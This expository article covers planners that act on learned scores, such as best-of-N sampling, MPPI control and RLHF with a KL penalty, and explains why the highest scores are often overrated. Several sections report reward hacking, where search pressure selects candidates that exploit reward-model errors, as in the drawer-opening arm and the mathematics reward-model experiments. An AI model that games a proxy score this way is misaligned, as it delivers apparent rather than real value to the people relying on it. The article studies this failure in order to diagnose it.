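# Choosing Actions by a Learned Score Whose Highest Values Were Never Checked

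## Planners that act on a learned score

Many AI systems decide what to do by generating several candidates, scoring each one with a trained model and acting on the one that scores highest. Language models can choose answers this way, as can robot controllers choosing movements. The trained model replaces a more direct evaluation, such as trying out each movement, that would be too slow or expensive to do for every candidate. The outcome then depends on the few highest-scoring candidates, and the model's training data often contain few examples like them.

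Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied a simulated robot arm that has to open a drawer. At each control step their program takes a default motion, copied from demonstrations, and makes 256 noisy variants of it. It simulates every variant 20 steps ahead, and a small neural network scores the results. In one version the network learned from the judgments of one of the two researchers, who watched 300 pairs of short clips and marked the better clip in each or answered "can't tell". At the most aggressive setting the arm executes the first action of the top-scored motion, and the program repeats the process from the new position. The drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs at that setting, although the default motion alone opened it every time.

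The 256 variants are the *proposals*, the candidates before any selection by score. The network's number for a variant is its *learned score*. The variant's *true value* is its worth by the standard that the score stands in for, here the simulator's measure of progress on the drawer. People can find out a true value only by executing the candidate, proving it correct or judging it independently. The *score error* is the learned score minus the true value, so a motion with a score of 9 and a true value of 6 has an error of +3. A *planner* is any procedure that generates proposals and favours those with high learned scores.

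*Search pressure* is how strongly the planner favours high-scoring proposals. Bakshi and Bose used a planner called Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI), which normally takes a weighted average of all the proposals and executes its first action. Each proposal's weight is proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is a temperature. If two proposals' scores differ by 1, the higher-scored one gets 1.4 times the weight of the other at λ = 3, the gentle setting. At λ = 0.01, the hard setting, the ratio is e^100, and the average is in practice the top-scored proposal.

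### The same procedure in other systems

For language models, this procedure is called *best-of-N*. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm draws N answers to a prompt from the language model, scores each one with a reward model, and returns the answer with the highest score. N sets the search pressure. The true value might be whether a proof is correct, whether a program passes its tests, or whether people find the reply helpful.

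The drawer program uses *model-predictive control*, in which a planner carries out only the first part of its plan, observes what happened and plans again. Replanning can repair a bad choice, but it also requires more choices. A drawer episode lasts 150 steps, so the program chooses among 256 proposals 150 times.

Other planners search using a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) examines two such models. Each converts camera images into vectors and predicts the vector that a sequence of actions would lead to. The score is the distance between that prediction and the vector of a goal image, with smaller distances being better. In each of 30 rounds, the planner draws 300 action sequences and keeps the ten with the best scores. Every round after the first draws its sequences around the previous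 ten, so by the last round the score has strongly influenced which sequences are drawn. The planner then executes the average of the final ten, without scoring that average.

Ramasubramanian (2026), in *The Tail and the Judge*, treats language-model sampling and world-model planning as one problem with two ways to fail. The pool of candidates may contain nothing worth choosing, or the judge that scores them may make errors that change which one is chosen. Enlarging the pool is the natural fix for the first failure, but it also makes the search more likely to find candidates that the judge overrates.

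### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a number, so developers often train scores on pairs. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

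Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that comparisons therefore determine the score only up to an added constant. They also prove that when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, ideal training recovers the true preference probabilities, but only for the kinds of pairs that the data contain. The labels themselves can be faulty; the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who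 rewards a confident but wrong answer.

Training data are sparse among the best candidates because random pairs rarely contain two of them. If both members of each pair are drawn at random from the planner's proposals, both will belong to the best 1% in about one pair out of 10,000, so a set of 2,000 pairs has about a one in five chance of containing such a pair. Those few comparisons also carry little information, since very good candidates tend to be close in value. At a difference of 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the better candidate wins only 55% of the time. Consistent with this, Pukdee and colleagues find that accuracy depends on the size of the differences and on how well the comparisons connect the candidates that matter at test time.

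Developers can get more good examples by using a stronger model or rewriting answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, warn that a score trained naively on such examples may pick up their superficial features. The source of the comparisons also affects accuracy on ordinary data. Pukdee and colleagues trained a score on each of four public datasets and tested them all on held-out pairs from one of the four. Accuracy ranged from 74% for the score trained on a safety-focused dataset to 82% for the score trained on the same dataset as the test pairs.

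### Two meanings of "tail"

Researchers use "tail" for two different things. One is the *upper tail of the score*, the top few per cent of proposals when ranked by learned score. With 256 proposed motions, the top 1% is two or three.

The *error tail* describes how fast the probability of a very large score error falls as the size of the error grows. A light tail falls off quickly. In a Gaussian (the bell curve), for example, a value lies more than five standard deviations above the mean about once in 3.5 million draws. A heavy tail falls off more slowly than any exponential. In Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution, a value that far above the mean occurs about once in 620 draws.

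When a planner picks the proposal with the highest learned score, that proposal tends to be worth less than its estimate, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. This happens because a proposal can score very high either because it is good or because its score has a large positive error. The share of overrated proposals among the highest scores depends partly on how common large positive errors are. Nobody can tell this from the scores alone, because a long upper tail of scores could equally come from excellent proposals.

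### Order, magnitude and order among the best

A score has the right order if better candidates usually get higher numbers, and the right magnitude if the numbers match the true values. A score can easily have the right order without the right magnitude. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-N depends only on how the score ranks the candidates, so doubling every score does not change the choice. Magnitude matters when a planner compares a score with a fixed threshold, for example to decide whether to act. It also matters in MPPI at ordinary temperatures, where the size of a score difference sets the weights.

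A score can order most answers correctly and still misorder the best ones. Suppose a score puts the worst of 1,000 answers first and ranks the other 999 perfectly. It orders 99.8% of all pairs correctly, but a planner that takes the top-scored answer gets the worst one.

That example is artificial, but the same thing can happen without an outlier. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses the case in which correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers' scores vary more. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common and their scores are Gaussian, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. A correct answer then outscores an incorrect one 67% of the time, but among answers that score above 4, incorrect ones outnumber correct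 ones by about 17 to 1.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports an example from a language model. The reward model placed one response at the 99.8th percentile of everything it scored. The response was long and worked through several mathematical steps, but its answer was wrong and it ignored the required format.

World models show a milder version of this problem. Zhang and Li executed the candidates and measured how far the top-scored one fell short of the best, on a scale where 0 means it was the best available and 1 means it was no better than a random pick. For one model on a maze task, the result was 0.39 among candidates proposed in the first search round and 0.61 among those proposed in the last. The score was useful in both rounds, but less so among candidates that had already been selected using it. Zhang and Li suggest that these candidates resemble one another, and that the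 score is worst at distinguishing the differences that remain.

The reverse case is more encouraging. In a theoretical calculation by Zhang and colleagues, a score that ranks the best 10% of answers correctly but misgrades the rest performs nearly as well as an error-free score once search pressure is moderate.

### How far selection moves from the proposals

To compare planners, researchers measure how much each planner's choices differ from its proposals. The two common measures both start from the probability that the planner chooses a candidate, divided by the probability that it proposes that candidate.

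The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average logarithm of that ratio over the candidates the planner chooses. It is zero if the planner picks at random. For best-of-N, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly, from 0.64 for the best of 4 answers to 4.5 for the best of 256. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds that the formula is close to the actual value when N is small relative to the number of possible answers.

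The *chi-squared distance* subtracts one from the ratio, squares the result, and averages over the proposals. Squaring makes it far more sensitive to a few candidates whose probability rises steeply. For best-of-N it equals (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which is 1.3 for the best of 4 and 127 for the best of 256. Huang and colleagues use the coverage coefficient, which is the chi-squared distance plus one.

The arithmetic differs slightly for one fixed batch of 256 motions, as in the drawer program. Choosing a single motion raises its weight from 1/256 to 1, which gives a chi-squared distance of 255, whose square root is about 16. Bakshi and Bose prove that the gain in true value differs from the gain in learned score by at most this square root times the standard deviation of the score errors across the proposals.

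The bound shows how errors that are small on average can lead to a bad choice. Suppose 255 motions have no score error and one has an error of +1.6, so the standard deviation of the errors is about 0.1. If the overrated motion gets the highest score, the planner's expected gain is too high by 1.6, which is 16 times the standard deviation.

### What counts as a validated tail

A *validated tail* is an upper tail in which someone has measured the true value of the planner's own proposals, using an evaluator independent of the score. The evaluator must be independent because a person who supplied the training labels may repeat the same mistakes when checking the result. Bakshi and Bose note that such a check cannot detect a bias that the labeller and the score share.

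*Held-out accuracy*, the share of pairs a score orders correctly on data like its training data, does not count as a check of the score's highest values. Bakshi and Bose trained a network on 500 computer-generated drawer labels, and it ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly. Across the planner's own proposals, though, its scores had almost no correlation with true value (0.07). The problem is mainly that they measured accuracy on held-out pairs rather than on those proposals. Gui and colleagues, working with the pools of answers from which best-of-N selects, found that ranking accuracy predicted trouble about as well as a statistic designed for the highest scores.

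Good calibration on average is not a check of the highest scores either. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct. If the score is wrong only in the top 1% of answers, the average calibration error over all answers changes by at most one percentage point, but best-of-256 takes its answer from that top 1% about 92% of the time.

Some developers train several copies of a score and treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. But the copies usually learn from the same labels, so they can make the same mistakes, and a shared mistake produces no disagreement. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, the disagreement among five copies understated the true spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

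A planner may work well even if its highest scores were never validated. One of Zhang and Li's planners solved the maze task in 91% of episodes when it could replan. But when they executed the final candidates from a single search, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 76% of episodes and a randomly chosen one in 77%. The wide search and replanning made up for a final choice by score that contributed almost nothing.

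Most planners have to use a learned score whose highest values haven't been checked, since the score was meant to avoid the work of measuring true value. Their designers still have to decide when a planner can act on the highest score, and how hard it can search before doing so.

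## Which part of the score a search depends on

How hard a planner can safely search depends on the true value of proposals with scores near the top. For best-of-N, a short calculation shows how near the top these proposals are.

### The rank of the winner

A proposal's quantile u is the share of proposals for the same task that score lower. Assuming N proposals are drawn independently and no two scores are equal, a proposal at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 all score lower. Each of them scores lower with probability u, so they all do with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N proposals could win, so the density of the winner's quantile is N u^(N−1).

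The *value-by-rank curve* Q(u) is the average true value of proposals at quantile u. Averaging Q over the winner's possible positions gives the expected true value of best-of-N:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues used this form in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), and Gui and colleagues based their analysis on it. At N = 1 every quantile has the same weight, so V(1) is the average over all proposals. As N grows, the weight moves towards u = 1.

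The winner comes from the top fraction d of scores with probability 1 − (1 − d)^N, since it falls outside that fraction only if all N proposals do.

| N | Winner's average quantile | Winner from top 10% | Winner from top 1% | Winner from top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 0.985 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | 0.996 | nearly 100% | 92% | 23% |
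| 4,096 | 0.9998 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 98% |

If the drawer program's 256 variants are independent, its hard setting picks a motion from the top 1% in about 139 of the 150 choices in an episode. The formula does not cover planners that use earlier scores to decide what to propose next, such as the world-model planners that Zhang and Li studied.

### When more search lowers true value

Take a made-up score for answers that are either correct or incorrect. In the lower half of the ranking, 10% of answers are correct. From the median to the 99th percentile 90% are correct, and in the top 1% only 10% are. The integral becomes

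V(N) = 0.1 + 0.8 × (0.99^N − 0.5^N)

A random pick is correct 49% of the time. Best-of-N reaches 84% at N = 6, then falls to 52% at N = 64 and 16% at N = 256.

In the made-up example, the best N is only 6, although the defect begins at the 99th percentile. Another proposal changes the outcome only if it outscores the current best. The probability that the best of N proposals lies below quantile u and the new one lies above it is u^N (1 − u), which is largest at u = N/(N + 1). The effect of going from 64 proposals to 65, for example, depends mainly on how Q changes around the 98.5th percentile. In the made-up example, Q is flat between the median and the 99th percentile. Once the proposals almost certainly include one from the upper half, adding more brings little further benefit and increases the risk of drawing one from the top 1%.

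Gui and colleagues use this calculation to prove that V(N) can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere. They also prove that V(N) has no more turning points than Q. It can have fewer, since V(N) may rise throughout even if Q dips slightly.

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger result, that V(N) has at most one turning point for any bounded true value. V(N) could then improve steadily, decline steadily, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. The result holds if Q has a single turn, but not for every curve. Suppose that in the made-up example the top 0.001% of answers were again 90% correct. Best-of-N would peak at 84%, fall to about 11% at N = 1,000 and climb back to 90% by N = 1,000,000. Gui and colleagues' theorem allows these two turning points.

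Averaging over many prompts can also produce curves with several turns. Gui and colleagues give the example of Q peaking early on easy prompts and late on hard ones. The assumption of a single peak matters in practice because it would justify stopping the search at the first decline.

### Recalibrating the score does not help

Developers often recalibrate a score, for example by converting its raw numbers into probabilities that match observed success rates. Best-of-N depends only on ranks, so a conversion that preserves the order doesn't change which answer is chosen. In the made-up example, the result at N = 256 stays at 16%. Only a correction that moved the top 1% below other answers would improve that result.

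Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so only the score's ranking within each prompt matters. Pooling prompts can make a score look better than it is. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured this on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The verifier gave higher scores on average to tasks that the system solved more often, with a correlation of 0.59. A randomly chosen correct attempt outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one 79% of the time across all tasks, but 75% of the time within a task. Part of the pooled accuracy came from higher scores on easier tasks, which do not help a planner choose among attempts at one task.

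Planners that use the score only to accept or reject candidates depend on a much wider range of its values. Iyengar compares best-of-N with a planner that picks at random among all the candidates that pass a threshold. As N grows, the threshold planner's success rate approaches the average for all the candidates it accepts, while best-of-N's approaches the rate for candidates with the very highest scores. In the made-up example, a planner that picked at random among the answers scoring above the median would be correct about 88% of the time at N = 256, compared with 16% for best-of-N using the same score. Iyengar notes that which planner does better depends on the score. Best-of-N does better if the highest-scoring candidates are the most reliable.

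Iyengar also gives a version for coarse scores, where many candidates tie. If 5% of all candidates share the highest possible score and the planner breaks ties at random, a large search ends with the average true value of that 5%, and searching more candidates does not improve it.

### Defects too rare to appear in a small search

Suppose two scores have the same value-by-rank curve except in the top fraction d. Their results can differ only when the winner comes from that fraction. Gui and colleagues conclude that the two values of V(N) differ by at most

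(highest true value − lowest true value) × (1 − (1 − d)^N)

Suppose d = 0.001 and true values lie between 0 and 1. At N = 32, the chance that the search picks a candidate from the top 0.1% of scores is about 3%, so even a total failure in that range would lower average success by at most about 3 percentage points. A test that ran best-of-32 once on each of 500 prompts could easily miss a drop of that size, because its margin of error would be about 4 points at a success rate near 50%. At N = 4,096 the chance rises to 98%, and the same defect would affect nearly every choice. The change happens around N = 1/d, which is 1,000 here.

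The bound implies that a defect in the top 0.1% can do little harm to a planner limited to 32 proposals. But it also means that a good result at a small N is weak evidence about performance at a much larger one. Gui and colleagues prove that no test over a finite range of N can rule out a decline at larger N. For any curve and any tested range, another curve stays arbitrarily close to it throughout that range but later returns to the average of a random pick.

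Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *ROC-n-reroll* that results at low compute do not, in general, predict results at high compute. They trace the accuracy of best-of-N on a single problem to the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers that pass a threshold against the share of incorrect answers that pass it, for every possible threshold. A large search depends on the corner of the curve where the threshold is so high that almost no answers pass. Two verifiers can differ in that corner even if their curves are nearly identical elsewhere.

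### Training with a KL penalty

Developers also use learned scores to train the model that produces the answers. To keep training from changing the model too much, they usually subtract a penalty from the score, equal to β times the KL divergence from the starting model. In the ideal result, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(score/β), and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. A smaller β increases the search pressure by shifting more probability to the highest-scoring answers.

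Zhang and colleagues calculate what this does to true value under strong assumptions. For each prompt, the true values of the starting model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The learned scores have the same even spread, and each learned score is an exact function f of the true value, with no random noise. The inverse f⁻¹(u) is then the true value of the answer with learned score u. Since the scores are evenly spread, u is also the answer's quantile, so f⁻¹(u) plays the role of Q(u). The expected true value after training is

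∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β (e^(1/β) − 1))

This has the same form as the best-of-N formula, with a weight that rises exponentially in u. At β = 0.1, about 63% of the weight falls on the top tenth of the score. The KL divergence depends only on β, not on f, and is about 1.30 at β = 0.1. Best-of-9 is close to this, with a KL divergence of 1.31 and 61% of its winners from the top tenth. Under these assumptions, a penalty of β acts much like best-of-N with N a little below 1/β. Khalaf and colleagues find an even closer match when N is random, equal to one plus a Poisson draw. At the same average score, the KL divergence of this method exceeds the ideal by less than 0.007.

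Zhang and colleagues use the formula to compare scoring errors among the best and worst answers. In their "top c% wrong" case, the score ranks everything correctly except the best c% of answers, whose order it reverses. In "worst c% wrong", it reverses the order of the worst c% instead. With errors at the top, true value looks acceptable while the model stays close to its starting point, but falls behind as the model moves further away. Errors at the bottom have far less effect. For c = 10% and β = 0.1, the formula gives an expected true value of 0.900 with an error-free score. Reversing the order of the best tenth lowers this by about 0.010, compared with about 0.000001 for the worst tenth.

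Even reversing the order of the best tenth of answers does limited damage. The answer with the highest learned score then has a true value of 0.9, so searching harder can't push the result far below that, while a random answer is worth only 0.5. Search does worse than a random pick only if poor answers also get top learned scores. For a planner, the critical region is therefore the one with high *learned* scores, whatever the true value of the answers there, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe it as the one with high reward.

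Khalaf and colleagues tested the effect of errors among the highest scores, using 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the learned score equal to the true value except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made true value fall as the learned score rose. The true value of the responses picked by best-of-N rose with N and then fell. With only the top 5% of responses affected, a softer selection rule that sometimes picks lower-scored responses gave about 10% more true value than best-of-N from around N = 50, where best-of-N picks an affected response 92% of the time.

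The training formula describes the ideal end point, which a real training run may not reach. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse how policy-gradient training proceeds. This is the usual method, and it raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average. They prove that scoring errors on outputs the starting model rarely produces have almost no effect on training. An overrated answer with the highest score may therefore do no harm if the model almost never generates it. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with the length of training, and the proof uses a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients.

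Shang and colleagues also show that training can stall on mediocre outputs that the model already produces often. If the score wrongly marks those outputs down, the model can improve faster. So the effect of an error in training depends on how often the model produces the output as well as on the output's rank. Best-of-N avoids this complication because the model proposing its outputs doesn't change.

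### A fall in accuracy on mathematics problems

Gui and colleagues tested their account with real reward models. They had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. They scored these answers with several reward models and varied only the input to the reward model. Since the answers never changed, any difference in results had to come from a change in the value-by-rank curve.

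A reward model normally receives the question as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's reply. In the answer-only condition, it received only the answer, as the user's message. Two further controls kept the normal layout. One replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", and the other paired each answer with the question from a different problem. The results for Tulu-3 8B, an open reward model, were as follows.

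| Input to the reward model | Ranking accuracy | Correctness of top 1% compared with average answer | Best N tested | Loss from best N to N = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Question masked | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points (−1.4 to 3.4) |

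The data clearly support a fall only in the answer-only condition. The curve also turned down there, as the theory requires, with the top 1% of answers correct less often than an average answer. With the normal input, the measured loss was half a point and could be due to chance.

Gui and colleagues conclude that the missing question cannot be the whole cause of the answer-only result. The masked condition also withheld the question but produced no clear fall, and neither did supplying the wrong question. They consider the change of layout, which put the answer in the user's place, an important possible factor, but they did not test it by itself.

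Length does not explain the failure either. In the answer-only condition, Tulu's highest-scoring answers were shorter than the rest and contained fewer equations. They were also less likely to put the final answer in the box that the grading program reads, so the program may have marked some of them wrong because of their format rather than their mathematics.

The failure was also uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, each with the normal and the answer-only input. Of these 16 combinations, only Tulu's answer-only run on MATH-500 showed a supported fall. Results on the same task kept improving up to N = 256 with another reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B.

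The Tulu experiment confirms the link between the curve and the result of the search, but it does not show a score that looks good on average and fails only among its highest values. The exact calculation puts the best N at 3, which corresponds to a turn in the curve near the 75th percentile of the score, and a quarter of all answers lay above that point. The ranking accuracy of 58% was already a warning.

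### Why an average cannot certify the top

The made-up score from earlier in this section has that property. A randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one 88% of the time. Repairing the top 1%, so that 90% of those answers were correct, would raise this figure only to 90%, but it would raise the success rate of best-of-256 from 16% to 90%. The two scores would look similar on a benchmark because only about 2% of random pairs contain an answer from the top 1%.

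Average accuracy can still help predict how well a search performs. *RewardBench 2 (2025)*, a benchmark that measures the accuracy of reward models across several domains, finds that its results are a strong signal of best-of-N performance. Scores that rank most answers well may often rank the best ones well too, as Gui and colleagues' results with public reward models suggest. But this pattern is empirical, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will hold for an untested reward model.

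The evidence is weaker for training. *RewardBench 2* treats good benchmark accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model against a reward model. Shang and colleagues designed versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to the errors expected to harm training most. These versions usually correlated with RLHF results better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

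Checking more candidates at random is an inefficient way to test the highest scores. Among 500 randomly chosen candidates, about five will score in the top 1%, and there is a 61% chance that none will score in the top 0.1%. To predict how best-of-256 will behave, an evaluator has to look mainly at these few high-scoring candidates.

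## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A score's highest values can mislead a planner even if the score is no less accurate there than elsewhere, because random errors are enough to cause the optimizer's curse.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They studied decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that a manager who takes those estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed. In 1984, Harrison and March studied the gap between a decision's expected and actual results, which they called "postdecision surprise". Economists call a related effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Many researchers now use "winner's curse" for both effects.

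### Why selection favours overrated options

Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ its estimate. Suppose every estimate is unbiased, which means that its errors would average zero if the analysts could repeat it many times. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate. Then

E[V_i*] ≥ E[μ_i*]

The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error. That error averages zero, because the estimates don't affect which option is truly best. So the chosen option's error averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors ever put a different option first. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors, even if they are not independent.

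Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with three options whose true value is zero. Each estimate has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. The average gap grows to 1.54 with 10 options and 2.51 with 100.

The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the noise, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they differ by three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper reported a disappointment of 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case because of a mistake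 in the simulation. A planner's best proposals often resemble one another, so the disappointment tends to be large.

### Overstatement without a worse choice

Now suppose that the options differ in true value. Their true values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score adds independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. Half of the variation in the scores is then real and half is noise, so the best guess for an option with score V is V/2. In general, if true values have mean m and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², the best guess is

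m + (V − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The corrected estimate is the *posterior mean*, the average true value of options with a given score. Statisticians call the correction *shrinkage* because it pulls each score towards the overall mean.

| Number of options | Top score if all are worth zero | Top score if values vary | True value of that option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
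| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

If the options' true values vary, the top score among 100 options overstates that option's true value by 1.77. Both the overstatement and the chosen option's true value grow with the number of options. Shrinkage halves every score but leaves the order unchanged, so the planner should make the same choice and expect less from it. Under these assumptions, the optimizer's curse is no reason to search less.

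Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in *The optimizer’s curse*. In his account, a person may choose well, and the curse is that a naive estimate of the result is too optimistic.

Noise still lowers the value of the option the planner picks. With 100 options, the best one is worth 2.51 on average, while the planner's pick is worth 1.77. Shrinkage cannot recover the difference, because the score contains no further information about which option is best.

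### When the planner could do something else

Overstatement leads to a wrong choice if the planner compares the top score with an alternative whose value it knows more precisely. Suppose the planner in the example with 100 options can also take a guaranteed value of 2.5. The top score averages 3.55, so the top-scoring option looks better, but it is worth only 1.77 on average.

In about 98% of such searches the top score exceeds 2.5, so a planner that takes scores at face value refuses the sure option. The posterior mean is half the score, so refusing is right only if the top score exceeds 5, which happens in about 2% of searches.

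Many planners have such an alternative. They can ask a person, do nothing or use a default action, like the motion that opened the drawer every time. The overstatement also matters when a developer uses the score to decide whether a longer search is worthwhile, because the top score rises faster than the true value as the search continues.

### When some scores are noisier than others

Errors can also change which option is the best choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one option has a score of 3 with noise of standard deviation 2, and another has a score of 2 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. True values again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula multiplies the first score by 1/(1 + 4), which gives an estimated true value of 0.6, and the second by 1/(1 + 0.25), which gives 1.6, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

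Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goodness estimate biaser*, describes a planner choosing among ten plans with precise estimates and ten with noisy ones, and points out that the highest estimate tends to come from the noisy group. With the noise levels above, choosing the highest score selects a noisy plan about nine times in ten, and the chosen plan is worth about 0.85 on average. Choosing from the same 20 scores by posterior mean, which accounts for how noisy each score is, selects a precise plan about nine times in ten and raises the average value to about 1.4.

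Learned scores are probably noisier for kinds of proposal that were rare in the model's training data. A planner that picks the highest score will then tend to choose these unfamiliar proposals, because their scores vary most.

### Chains of choices

When a planner makes many choices in a row, the errors do not cancel, because the estimate it picks each time tends to be too high. Gelman considers a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and the decision-maker then picks one of two options. An analyst who enters the higher of the two estimated payoffs for each situation, and then averages over the situations, will overestimate the value of the whole tree.

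Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, estimates the value of an action partly from the highest estimated value in the next state. Thrun and Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that taking this maximum makes the estimates too high, and the excess then spreads backwards from later states to earlier ones. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) uses one set of estimates to pick the action and a second set, trained on different experience, to estimate its value. This helps with random errors, which differ between the two sets, but does not remove an error that both sets share.

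### Confident answers that are wrong more often

A score is unbiased if options with a true value of 2 get an average score of 2. It is calibrated if options with a score of 2 have an average true value of 2. In the example with 100 options, the raw scores are only unbiased and the halved scores are only calibrated. The halved scores remain accurate on average even when we choose the option with the highest one. That top score averages 1.77, which is also the average true value of the chosen option.

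Selecting the most confident answers can make a calibrated score miscalibrated, because answers to the same problem share its difficulty. Suppose that answers with a stated confidence of 85% are right 85% of the time overall. Four fifths of them are for easy problems, where 95% are right, and the rest are for hard problems, where 45% are right. If a planner draws 32 answers to each problem and keeps the most confident, the answer it keeps for an easy problem usually has a confidence well above 85%. The selected answers at 85% therefore come mostly from hard problems, and their accuracy falls towards 45%, although the scoring model has not changed.

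Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, measured how accuracy at a given confidence falls when the highest-scoring answer is selected. Their verifier, a model with nine billion parameters, estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Among single answers given a confidence of 80–90%, 92% were correct. When the verifier chose the best of 32 answers, only 78% of the winners in that confidence range were correct. Zhuang and colleagues explain that selection favours answers whose confidence is mistakenly high, and that the competing answers' scores contain information about the problem's difficulty.

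Zhuang and colleagues calibrated the scores on single answers, then selected the highest-scoring of 16 answers with each of 113 combinations of answering model and verifier. In 111 of these combinations, confidence in the selected answers exceeded their accuracy. In all 126 of their runs, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the number of candidates grew.

This overestimation matters for systems that act without review when confidence exceeds a threshold. Zhuang and colleagues used statistical tests on single answers to certify thresholds for keeping the error rate below 5%. When they then selected the highest-scoring of 16 answers, the observed error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 combinations. They observed no such violations when they certified the thresholds on selected answers instead.

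Calibrating on selected answers also helped. Zhuang and colleagues fitted a correction that uses the selected answer's confidence, the average score of the candidates and the number of candidates. Across 184 settings, including some in which systems used confidence to decide when to reason for longer, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 20.5 percentage points to 2.7. On datasets not used to fit the correction, overconfidence of up to 6.1 points remained. The correction does not change which answer is selected, and fitting it requires knowing which selected answers are correct.

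### Gains that do not exist

Selection can favour systematic errors as well as random ones, and systematic errors remain when a model is retrained on new data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show this with a treatment whose strength can be anything from 0 to 1. In one version of their example, the benefit rises in a straight line to 1 at a strength of 0.99, then drops to zero at full strength. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data. The line's typical error is only about 0.06, but its highest prediction is a benefit of 0.995 at full strength, where the real benefit is zero.

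The analyst already has unlimited data, so more would not help. A second line fitted to separate data could not serve as a check on the first, because the two lines would be the same. Bastani and colleagues prove a similar result for models flexible enough to represent the truth. Developers restrain such models to stop them from fitting noise. This pulls predictions towards zero where data are sparse, which can also produce imaginary gains.

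They then simulated refugee resettlement. Several countries use algorithms that predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each city and assign people accordingly. Researchers had reported employment gains of 22–75% from such assignments, but they had calculated those gains from predictive models without observing the outcomes of the new assignments. Bastani and colleagues made a synthetic dataset that closely resembles the real data, except that no assignment can do better than a random one. On this dataset, the usual algorithm and evaluation produced estimated gains of around 60%.

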